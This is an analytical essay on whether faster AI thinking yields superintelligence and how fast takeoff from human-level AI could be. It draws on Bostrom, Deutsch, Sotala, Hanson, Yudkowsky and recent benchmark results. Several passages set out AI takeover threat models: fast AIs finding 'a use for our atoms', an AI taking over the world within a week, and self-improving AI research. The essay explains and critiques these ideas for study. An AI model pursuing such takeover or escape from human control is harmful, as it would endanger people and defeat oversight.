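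Better reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments a scientist needs, but even a perfect reasoner has to wait for some results. Suppose a scientist has a billion equally likely hypotheses and can run experiments that answer yes or no. On average, one such answer can't rule out more than half of the remaining hypotheses. A perfect reasoner who always ruled out half would need about 30 experiments to find the right hypothesis, while a weaker one who ruled out only a quarter each time would need about 72. If each experiment took a month, the perfect reasoner would take two and a half years and the weaker one six years.

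The scientist can do better than that in two ways. One is to design experiments that return more than a yes or no, as genome sequencing does. Amodei expects AI to help with this by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from each round. The other is to run experiments at the same time. If the scientist can write down all 30 questions in advance, 30 laboratories could answer them in one month, but if each question depends on the previous answer, the work still takes 30 months. Running many experiments at once also takes equipment, materials and people, which thinking faster doesn't directly produce.

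A fast mind could also avoid waiting by working in a simulated environment that speeds up along with it, as in Hutter's case of uniform acceleration. Engineers already test designs in simulation where they understand the physics well. But a simulation contains only what its builders put into it and what follows from that. Hutter mentions that discovering new physics would be harder or impossible in a virtual world. Kelly accepts that simulations of cells could run very fast, but says that scientists would have to check them against real cells, which grow at their usual rate. After enough checking, a good simulation could replace many later experiments, so most of the waiting would come at the beginning.

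### Speed against an opponent

In a contest, a fast mind only needs to act before its opponent does. Both sides have to wait for the same slow world, so a small advantage in speed can be worth a lot. Sandberg reports that delays in automated share trading fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010, and that people have valued a one-millisecond lead at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Human traders can't compete at that speed. Deadlines in warfare are also already tight for people. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, and about five between Islamabad and Delhi.

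Acting fast is also risky, because the faster side may have to act before it has enough information. In 2013, the Israeli military posted a tweet to mark 40 years since the Yom Kippur war. Trading programs treated it as news of a current conflict, and the oil price jumped.

One AI safety researcher uses the idea of a speed advantage to explain why AI might be dangerous. Listeners first watch an extreme slow-motion video, filmed from a passing train, of people at a railway station who barely move. The researcher then argues that if AIs were faster than people by as much as transistors are faster than neurons, we would seem as still to them as plants or rocks, and they would have 10 million years of their own time in each calendar year to find a use for our atoms. The researcher tried the argument on about 30 people, half of them with the video, and reported that the video seemed to make people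 think harder about what could go wrong. This was an informal impression of how persuasive the argument is, and it doesn't show whether the argument is true.

One reader called a 10-million-fold speed-up of a whole mind completely implausible because of the heat it would produce. Another agreed that the figure was far too high, but thought a hundred-fold speed-up was realistic and that the argument mostly still held. The video probably slows people down by about 26 times, judging by the camera's frame rate. Other readers noted that thinking faster doesn't make a drone fly faster, and that moving something 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy.

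The hundred-fold speedup is the one worth taking seriously, because Sol already writes a few hundred times faster than people speak. At that speed, an AI gets 33 days of thinking while its human opponent sleeps for eight hours, and more than 15 minutes during a ten-second pause in conversation. It could check every sentence before saying it and hold many conversations at once. If it needed something done in the physical world, it could try to hire people, but they would work at human speed.

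Strategy games can test how much speed helps in a contest, but it is hard to separate the effect of speed from that of good judgement. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa in five straight games of StarCraft II, a game in which players build armies and fight in real time. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* describes the dispute that followed over whether the matches had been fair and whether the program made good decisions. MaNa later won a live game against a version with a more human-like view of the map by exploiting an obvious weakness in how it managed its units.

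In a small 2024 test, listed under Leong's name in the *'AlphaStar' directory* of research on StarCraft II, Leong tried to change speed alone. GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, played the game by reading written summaries and replying with orders. Its opponent was the game's "Very Easy" computer player, which follows fixed rules. GPT-3.5 normally took about six seconds per decision, and Leong slowed it down by adding delays of different lengths. It won all 10 games with no delay, and all 10 when decisions took twice as long (a 100% slowdown). At slowdowns of 200%, 300% and 400%, it won 9, 7 and 2 games. At 500%, when each decision took about 37 seconds, it lost every game.

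Earlier researchers had paused the game while GPT-3.5 was thinking, and the model won about half its games against a much stronger computer player. When Leong let the game keep running, the model lost to that player every time, even with no added delay. So in a real-time contest, a weak but fast player can beat one that plays better when it has time.

Ten games at each setting is a small sample, and another model would probably begin to lose at a different point than GPT-3.5 did. One reader argued that GPT-3.5 had never learned to play with a delay, and that a player who knew about the delay would choose a different strategy. GPT-3.5's messages give reason to doubt Leong's view that the quality of its decisions stayed high throughout. Almost 14 minutes into one game, it had over 12,000 unspent minerals and an army consisting only of workers, and it still described the game as being in its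 early stages.

The test also doesn't measure whether speed leads to insight. GPT-3.5 had the same abilities at every setting, and it did nothing during the added delays, so it never had more time to work on a problem. To test for insight, researchers would need to give a model a problem it fails to solve at first, let it keep thinking for much longer, and see whether it finds the answer.

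## Can more thinking time replace better thinking?

The direct version of the argument from speed works only if extra thinking time would produce ideas that people, in practice, would never have. Solving ordinary problems sooner would not be enough. A common objection is that a dog would not have human ideas no matter how fast it thought.

### The fast dog

Vinge used the example of a fast dog in 1993 to explain why a faster mind need not be a better one. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh used it to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He writes that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, he adds, and he doubts that a higher clock speed could replace them. The fast dog is also his first objection in a later book, extracted on Scroll.in.

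The point about experience is the weaker one, because a fast mind can also get some kinds of experience faster. A chess program can play millions of games against itself within hours. But a dog that watched all those games would probably still not learn chess.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replies that nobody has done the experiment. He thinks a dog might well learn to play a decent game of chess if someone could train it for thousands of years. People have taught animals simple arithmetic and some sign language, and a dog's brain is a network of neurons much like ours. He compares the dog to an Intel 286, an old processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if sped up. However, Yampolskiy's dog gets human knowledge from its trainer, and the 286 runs a program written by a human engineer, while Vinge's dog has only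 its own thoughts.

A bigger weakness of the dog argument is that the AI to be sped up is already at human level, so it has whatever dogs lack. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, say that the possibility of brain emulation undermines the dog argument, presumably for this reason. The dog example does suggest that speed can't close every gap in ability. But a critic who uses it against a fast human-level AI has to assume that there is another such gap above human level.

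### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that humans have crossed the only threshold that matters, and that every mind that has crossed it can think the same thoughts.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues from the theory of computation that human brains can think anything an AI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that technology can remove those limits. In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of simple rules. Some of these machines, called universal, can imitate any other whose rules are written on their tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a universal machine can carry out any procedure that consists of definite steps. A person with enough paper, time and patience can do the same.

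Deutsch also claims that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can help us past it, as pencil and paper already do. If it is anything else, he thinks Rees is really claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he likens to believing in the supernatural.

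In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch goes further, saying that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could make the intricate changes to its neurons needed to install one. Vinge similarly allows in an aside that a dog's mind might achieve more at high speed if someone had cleverly rewired it first. So both think an animal's mind would need different wiring as well as more speed, but they disagree about whether any mind could be as far above ours as ours is above a dog's.

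If Deutsch is right, a fast human-like mind can eventually reach any idea that any mind can reach. That would strongly support premise 3 of the direct argument, which says that such a mind would greatly exceed human performance. But it would also mean that a superintelligence is a person with more speed and memory, so Bostrom's quality superintelligence and Vinge's strong superhumanity would not be further kinds of mind.

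Deutsch concludes that people need not worry about AIs running on ever better hardware, because the same technology will speed up human thought. That depends on the technology reaching humans soon enough. OpenAI already sells a model that generates text up to 14 times faster than its standard version, but nobody knows how to speed up a human brain like that.

### Following the steps without understanding them

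In *Genius dogs*, a post to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) argues that a sped-up person could be a superintelligence if she ran the right program by hand, and guesses that the program might be short enough to memorise. He then argues, not very seriously, that dogs would do just as well. In his scheme, a trainer teaches twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Engineers then upload the poodles to an enormous computer, where they run up and down a virtual tape that holds the instructions. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the answer at each step is the one most dogs choose, and dogs that choose differently get a virtual electric shock.

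The poodles would perform feats of genius, but none of them would understand what they were doing. The intelligence would be in the program, which someone else would have to write. A person who ran the same program by hand could be just as ignorant. One reader in the discussion of Deutsch says they could have learned to carry out the rules of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea what the rules were for and could not have worked out a rule again after forgetting it.

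Running an AI by hand would also take a very long time. Erdil estimated that a leading language model of 2024 used 10¹¹ to 10¹² arithmetic operations per token. A person doing one operation a second would need 3,000 to 30,000 years to produce one token. A person sped up a million times would need one to twelve days, while an ordinary AI chip takes about 20 milliseconds.

Deutsch can reply that he never equated computing with explaining. But his separate argument about explanation is weaker than his argument about computation. A fact that no human could understand might still have an explanation that another kind of mind could understand. Deutsch would probably say that the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because people can explain things and chimpanzees can't. That may be true, but it shows only that people have crossed one threshold, not that there are no more.

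Time and memory also matter. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but most of the understanding would be in the notebooks, and no such ant will ever exist. Even at a million times human speed, a billion years of thought would take a thousand calendar years.

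Deutsch's own account of prehistory also counts against the idea that a universal mind will make progress if it just has enough time. He believes that people who could think as we do, or nearly so, lived for hundreds of thousands of years with almost no innovation. He blames cultures that trained children to fear anything new. If he is right, a mind can be capable of having any idea and still spend a very long time going over the same few. A fast AI could get stuck the same way, especially if it had no one to disagree with it.

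### Could a fast mind build a better one?

Bostrom thinks a fast mind could build smarter minds even if it couldn't become one, so his argument doesn't require people to be universal explainers. In his 2014 book, a system's direct reach is the set of problems it can solve by itself, and its indirect reach also includes those it could solve by first building other systems. He thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, since each could build the others.

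Bostrom's claim doesn't follow from speed alone. A fast dog will never build a human-level mind, so its indirect reach is hardly larger than an ordinary dog's. For a fast human-like mind, the claim is true only if human thinking, continued long enough, can produce a better kind of mind. In that case, quality superintelligence is already within humanity's indirect reach, and the fast mind would just reach it sooner.

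There is good reason to believe that more thinking time is enough, because designers don't have to understand everything their creations can do. Natural selection produced human minds without understanding anything, and programmers have long written chess programs that beat them. A fast researcher could therefore build a better mind by setting up a process of training or search and keeping whatever works best. Such a process takes computers, electricity and time, which fast thinking doesn't directly provide.

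Walsh doubts that being intelligent is enough to be able to improve intelligence. He points out that neural networks became much better at recognising speech without improving the algorithm that trained them; people had to improve it. This was a fair point about the speech recognisers of 2016, but it applies much less to a human-level AI, which by definition can do AI research about as well as a capable person. Walsh could still ask whether people are clever enough to design a better kind of mind, and nobody will know until someone has done it.

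### What experts do differently

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala draws on psychologists' studies of experts to examine how people become better thinkers. He concludes that experts have better mental representations, which are structures in the mind that stand for things in the world. A good representation lets the expert recognize which facts matter, predict what will probably happen next and decide what to do about it.

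An experienced firefighter often recognises the type of fire and knows at once how to fight it. In an unusual case, the firefighter imagines how a plan would unfold, for instance whether a rescue harness would injure the person wearing it. A novice has to reason through the options one at a time, which takes longer and often leads to a worse answer because they don't know which facts to consider.

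Sotala finds something similar in a forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, although they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so Sotala thinks they probably did not consider far more factors than everyone else. But they did work hard, and their method of breaking a question into parts and investigating each one took time.

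Time can turn a novice into an expert, but only if the novice gets feedback. Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, and become good at their job. Intelligence analysts may never find out, and Sotala cites a review that lists them among the professions that perform poorly. In some fields, people with long experience are hardly better than beginners.

Whether more thinking time can replace better thinking probably depends on whether a mind can check its own results. Where it can, as in chess, programming and much of mathematics, it can use extra time to become a better thinker. Elsewhere it has to wait for evidence from the world, and a fast mind that doesn't wait may only reinforce its mistakes.

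Sotala also expects AI to go beyond human experts. He accepts that some things, such as the weather far in the future, are too chaotic for anyone to predict, but sees no reason to think that people are close to the limit of what can be predicted. According to research he cites, people can handle only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop. An AI that could handle many more might predict things that no human could.

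The human limit may come from working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Sotala points out that engineers could not enlarge an emulated brain's working memory just by adding memory chips, because it seems to depend on how the brain selects relevant information. If so, equalising memory, as Deutsch proposes, could require redesigning the mind. Everitt and colleagues cite Sotala's work as an answer to the fast dog argument, but Sotala concedes the argument's main point, because his AI surpasses people by having better representations, which it would need at any speed.

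### What a million-fold speed-up buys

Extra speed helps less with a calculation when the work grows quickly as the problem gets bigger. The standard method for solving n linear equations with n unknowns takes roughly n³ steps. A mind that becomes a million times faster can therefore handle only 100 times as many equations in the same time, because 100³ is a million.

For other problems, the work grows much faster. Suppose someone has to make n yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the best combination is to try them all. That takes 2ⁿ steps, so each additional choice doubles the work. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a mind that becomes a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

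| Steps for a problem of size n | Largest n before the speed-up | Largest n after a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | 50 million |
| n² | 50 | 50,000 |
| n³ | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 70 |

Chess shows why a speed-up helps a good thinker much more than a bad one. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a player who examines every line must do 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead, counting each side's moves separately. A million-fold speed-up lets this player look fewer than four moves further ahead, but it gives more than twelve extra moves to a player who can tell which three moves are worth considering in each position. Deutsch observes that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search in this way.

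Errors are another problem for long chains of reasoning. If a mind gets each step of an argument right 99.9% of the time, the chance that a 1,000-step argument contains no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about 1 in 22,000. A faster mind finishes the argument sooner but has the same chance of getting it right.

But it can use the time it saves to try again. If it can recognise a sound argument, ten attempts at the 1,000-step argument give it a 99% chance of at least one success. It could also do every step three times and accept the majority answer, like Bostrom's poodles. If the mistakes are independent, a step then goes wrong about three times in a million, and the whole argument is sound 99.7% of the time.

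But mistakes are often not independent. Someone who has misunderstood a definition will probably misapply it all three times. Similarly, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that language models become more likely to make mistakes when the text they are working from contains their own earlier mistakes.

### Does complexity keep AI weak?

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that no AI will become god-like almost instantly, in two posts that Gwern quotes at length. His main example is computational chemistry, which uses computers to simulate molecules. Chemists get trillions of times more computing power for their money than they did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the amount of computation grows with the square of the problem's size.

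Naam then supposes that designing a mind is similar. If so, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from a square root. The AI provides twice the team's design effort, which is enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2.

Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get a mind 100% as intelligent. He also objects that Naam keeps the amount of computation fixed, when an AI could obtain more. If speed let an AI do a million times as much design work as the team in the same period, Naam's square law would let it reach 1,000 times the team's level. If each further level instead doubled the work required, the AI would climb about 20 levels. Nobody knows which law is right, or what a level of intelligence would be.

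Gwern's more general reply is that we can infer little about what an AI could achieve from theorems about complexity, because they usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is very hard in theory. In practice, people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Go and chess are also very hard in theory, yet machines play both far better than people do. Sometimes a hard problem can be avoided altogether. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can find its way using barcodes on the floor.

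He adds that a small advantage can have large effects. By his calculation, the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches. Walsh argues that speed has another limit, since no amount of it can solve undecidable problems, for which no program always gives the right answer. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve those, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

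Gwern argues convincingly against the claim that complexity will keep AI weak, but most of his examples involve better methods rather than faster computers. Researchers found the best route through 85,900 cities, for example, by using methods that didn't require checking every route. Naam's arithmetic would hardly limit an AI that could invent such methods, but an AI that just ran existing methods a million times faster would be able to handle only about 20 more choices on a 2ⁿ problem.

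### What happens when AI models think for longer

Researchers can test some of this by giving AI models more time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made an early comparison with people in *RE-Bench* (2024), which gave human experts and AI agents the same AI research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than the experts, but they gained less from extra time. Those agents are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a slower worker can overtake a faster one by making better use of the time.

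More recent results suggest that longer thinking helps up to a point. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), made a model keep thinking by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a set of 30 hard competition math problems rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. When they did this too often, the model could fall into repetitive loops, much like the tape loop Vinge predicted for minds that live too long. Gema and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), built tasks, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, on which longer reasoning made models less accurate.

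GPT-6 Astra's scores also levelled off at its highest effort setting. None of these studies gave a model anything like a thousand years of human thought, so they can't rule out eventual gains from much longer thinking. But they suggest that current models would need to get better at using the time.

Results on harder mathematics are less encouraging. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI gave models equal budgets on 68 Erdős problems, which are difficult questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model solved either two problems or none. These numbers are too small to show that the model matters more than the budget, because if two equally good models solved two problems between them, both successes would go to the same model about half the time. The result shows more clearly that the budget was not enough for at least 66 of the problems, whichever model used it,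 though a larger budget might have solved more.

To test research judgement, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else tackles their question. Still, Sotala's account of feedback would lead us to expect this mix of success and failure. An agent can run its code, see that it fails and fix it within minutes, but it has no such quick test of whether its research is any good.

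## How far is superintelligence from human-level AI?

To turn a human-level AI into what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence, someone, perhaps the AI itself, has to make it think better as well as faster. Disagreements about takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, are mostly about how much research this would require. Some people believe nearly all the difficulty lies in reaching human level, so superintelligence would need little further work. Others expect the research to stay as hard as it was before human level, or to get harder.

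The distance between two minds can mean how differently they perform or how much research it takes to get from one to the other. A large gap in performance can take little research to close, because a small change in design sometimes makes a large difference to what a mind can do.

### Effort divided by difficulty

In chapter 4 of his 2014 book, Bostrom writes the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

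Optimization power is the skilled effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. The system's rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. If a project doubles its effort, the system improves twice as fast if recalcitrance stays the same, but no faster than before if recalcitrance doubles too. The equation is true by definition, so it can't show that takeoff will be fast. That depends on how the two quantities change around human level.

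Bostrom expects optimization power to rise for two reasons. First, a system close to human level would attract money and researchers. Second, the system would later reach a point he calls crossover, after which it would do most of the work of improving itself, so each improvement would add to the effort behind the next.

He thinks recalcitrance depends on what people are trying to improve. It is high for companies and governments, which people already work hard to improve with modest results. For brain emulations it would probably fall after the first success, since researchers could then edit software instead of relying on slow brain scans. For AI programs he finds it hard to judge, but thinks it might be low. If a single missing idea is holding AI below human level, AI could leap past people once somebody finds that idea. An AI that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet.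 Its owners could also buy it far more hardware. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't rule out a slow one.

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, set the argument out step by step and added the premises she thought it needed. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Recalcitrance will fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
2. Effort on AI research will rise at that point.
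3. So AI will improve quickly for a while before crossover.
4. Either this improvement will be explosive in itself, or crossover will be close.
5. After crossover, effort will grow with the AI's own ability.
6. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
7. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace doubts step 4 most. Effort often rises after a technology shows promise, but the technology still doesn't do most of its own development. She imagines Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, the company becomes only 0.05% more productive, and the next improvement to the search engine arrives hardly any sooner.

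AI companies now look less like her example. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a summary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic reported that AI systems did 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the figure is roughly right, crossover is much closer for AI than it ever was for a search engine.

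Grace's other objections have held up well. She asked why anyone would build a human-level AI that could read very fast but hadn't already read most of the internet in training. Developers were training language models on huge amounts of internet text long before the models came close to human level, and they still do. She also expected developers to have bought plenty of hardware by then if it was cheap and helpful, and they have. So an AI that reaches human level will already have used most of these easy gains. As for the single missing idea, she thought that this rarely happens on a large scale, and that one could say the same about any project.

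*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and calls Bostrom's arguments circular. An AI that only needs to process more data might well do so in days, but that gives no reason to think researchers could design such an AI in days. This is a good objection to a takeoff lasting hours or days, which is the kind the essay discusses, but it is much weaker against one lasting a year or two.

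### The village idiot and Einstein

In his 2008 paper on global risk, Yudkowsky argues that people misjudge the distance between human-level AI and superintelligence because they compare humans only with other humans. They picture a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He thinks those two people are almost at the same point on a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and all the minds that someone could build. An AI could therefore take decades to approach the village idiot's level and then pass Einstein soon afterwards, which would surprise everyone watching. Bostrom uses the same argument in chapter 4.

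Biology gives some support to the idea that Einstein's brain differed only slightly in design from an ordinary person's. It had the same parts as anyone else's and was of ordinary size. Whatever lets people reason about things they have never seen must therefore be present in both brains.

But a small difference in design might still take engineers a long time to bridge. The *Critique* points out that the argument describes relative distances but not how long it would take to cross them. One reader replied that any meaningful measure of distance between minds should be at least somewhat related to the time needed to bridge it. That seems right, but the relationship could be loose, and we can check it in a few fields.

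Chess is the best-documented example. In 1967, the program Mac Hack VI played in human tournaments at about the level of a weak club player. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. So AI took thirty years of research to go from mediocre play to the level of the best human players, and only about ten more to far surpass them.

In Go, by contrast, programs improved slowly for decades and then quickly. They could beat complete beginners by about 1970, but in 2013 one of the best programs still needed a head start of four stones to beat a professional. Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, without a head start. In 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, and after three days of playing against itself it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee.

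Those three days may not be evidence of a fast takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) that AI systems often go from terrible to excellent within days of training, and that this has almost no bearing on takeoff. He argued that the speed of takeoff depends on how much better each finished system is than the one before it, and how long developers take to produce the next.

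Mathematics is the most recent case. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original problems, most of which take expert mathematicians hours or days. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a review of a forecasting survey, notes that OpenAI's o3 reportedly scored 24% at the end of 2024, beating the median forecast for the end of 2025. In July 2025, Epoch AI added a much harder set called Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

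The two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test, the first with 50 problems and the second with 43, after Epoch had dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors explain little of AI's rise from failing nearly all of the Tier 4 problems to solving nearly all of them within fourteen months. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, and the best model's 5% would correspond to about 9% on a test without errors.

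According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #189*, work that OpenAI published in October 2026 solved 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average of about three hours of computing per question. A month earlier, no model Epoch tested had solved more than two of 68 Erdős problems. OpenAI warns that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

These cases suggest that AI now crosses the human range faster than it used to, but this may not hold in every field. We can only time a crossing after it has finished, so the list leaves out the fields where AI is slow. A superintelligence has to be far ahead of people in virtually all fields, so it can't arrive until AI has crossed the human range in the slowest of them. Chess, Go and mathematics all have clear rules for what counts as success, which makes them unusually easy to train for. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians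 obsolete?* (2026) makes a similar point about programs that rewrite parts of their own code to get better at rewriting it. Such programs exist, but they don't yet show that general intelligence can improve itself at an accelerating rate.

### From apes to people

Nobody has measured how long it takes to reach general superintelligence, but human evolution offers indirect evidence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses it to argue against the view that each gain in intelligence is far harder to achieve than the last. If that view were right, evolution should have slowed down sharply as our ancestors became more intelligent. But he points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The earlier step took about two million years and the later one slightly less.

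He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Years alone are also a poor measure of evolutionary effort, because population size and the strength of selection matter too. The general pattern is still striking. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, which is recent in the history of brains. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, with much the same layout, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Natural selection achieved this without foresight, so engineers might find a similar step easier.

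There is also little reason to think that human intelligence is the upper limit. The human brain is limited by having to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Bostrom suggests that people are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, since we started one as soon as we could.

Christiano replies in "Takeoff Speeds" that evolution selected chimpanzees for things other than technological ability, so large and easy improvements in that ability were still available when our ancestors began to benefit from them. AI companies have selected for useful abilities from the start, so they are less likely to have missed such easy improvements.

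Another objection is that brains may explain less of the gap than they seem to. If people already had brains like ours during the long stagnation that Deutsch describes, the main change afterwards was how much knowledge each generation inherited. If the great leap was from learning alone to learning from everyone who came before, AI has already made it, because language models start with the written knowledge of humanity. Someone on Yudkowsky's side can answer that chimpanzees raised in human homes don't pick up human culture, so differences in the brain must matter too.

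The evolutionary argument is good evidence that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve just below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about how hard intelligence is to improve above that level, because evolution has not produced anything more intelligent than humans.

### What an AI would already have on arrival

From the start, an AI whose thinking was exactly as good as a person's could also run faster, remember far more and make copies of itself. GovAI says that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions more. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of such copies. On this view, AI can't stay at human level for long, because once its thinking is as good as ours,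 its other advantages put it ahead of us overall.

This is probably true, but it doesn't imply a sudden jump. AI systems had these advantages long before they could think as well as people. GPT-3.5 could already recall more facts than anyone alive, write faster than anyone could type, and serve millions of users at once, but its thinking was too poor for it to be human-level. If "human-level" describes an AI's overall usefulness, AI will reach that level while its thinking is still worse than ours, because speed and knowledge make up the difference, and it will still be some way from superintelligence. If the term describes the quality of its thinking, a human-level AI will already be well past us in overall performance. It might then be very close to the lowest level of superintelligence, an AI that clearly outperforms the best person in nearly every field. But AI would have covered that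 distance gradually over the preceding years, and would be no closer to ideas that people could never have.

### One simple idea or many pieces

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff in a series of blog posts, later collected as a book. Yudkowsky thought that one project might find a good enough design for a mind, and that the resulting AI could go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week. Hanson estimated that the AI's capability would have to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude, or some 60 doublings, in that time. That is a doubling every three hours or less, whereas the world economy takes about twenty years to double.

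Hanson believes a capable mind consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which a clever design can't replace and which are too numerous for any one team to produce. Innovators also buy, sell and copy each other's improvements, so he expects the world to advance together rather than be left behind by one machine. Yudkowsky replied that human brains already show what a change of design can do, and that an economy has never been able to redesign the brains of the people in it.

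Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives a newer version of Yudkowsky's view in "Foom & Doom" (2025). He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm. He infers that it must be very general, because people evolved to live in small bands of foragers yet have used it to learn quantum mechanics and build rockets. Researchers have not found this algorithm yet, and he doubts today's language models will reach superintelligence. He guesses that once an AI that uses such an algorithm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take zero to 30 more person-years of research.

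Byrnes gives such a small number because he expects an AI that has to work everything out for itself to look useless until its learning algorithm is nearly right. Language models were useful while still quite limited because they learned by imitating people. Once the algorithm was right, the new AI would improve very quickly, and it would not stop at human level, because it would not be copying people. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on an algorithm nobody has seen. Language models have also gone much further without it than most people expected. Byrnes could be right about the brain and still be wrong about how AI gets to superintelligence, if current methods get there first.

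Language models partly support each side of the 2008 debate. Their basic design is simple enough to write in a few hundred lines of code, and a single design learned to write poems, prove theorems and find software bugs, as Yudkowsky would expect. But it first had to train on trillions of words that people had written, which is the kind of accumulated content Hanson had in mind. It also favors Hanson's side that no company has moved far ahead of all the others in a week.

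### Do the easy gains run out?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond ours. One reason he gives is that good ideas usually get harder to find. Chipmakers, for example, need about 18 times as many researchers as they did in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density on schedule. He also points to fields such as chess, where computing power has grown exponentially but playing strength has risen by only a steady amount each year.

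The unit of measurement is a problem for the chess example. A lead of 400 rating points gives a player odds of ten to one, and 800 points gives a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether progress in intelligence looks fast or slow also depends on the scale, and no one has a natural scale for intelligence in general. In chess, steady progress was also enough for machines to pass every human player and keep improving.

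Chip research is the stronger example, because it shows progress getting harder over half a century. But the industry kept improving chips at the same pace by hiring more researchers, and AI companies may be able to add researchers by copying software. Thorstad's arguments are therefore better reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion than to doubt that AI will reach superintelligence at all.

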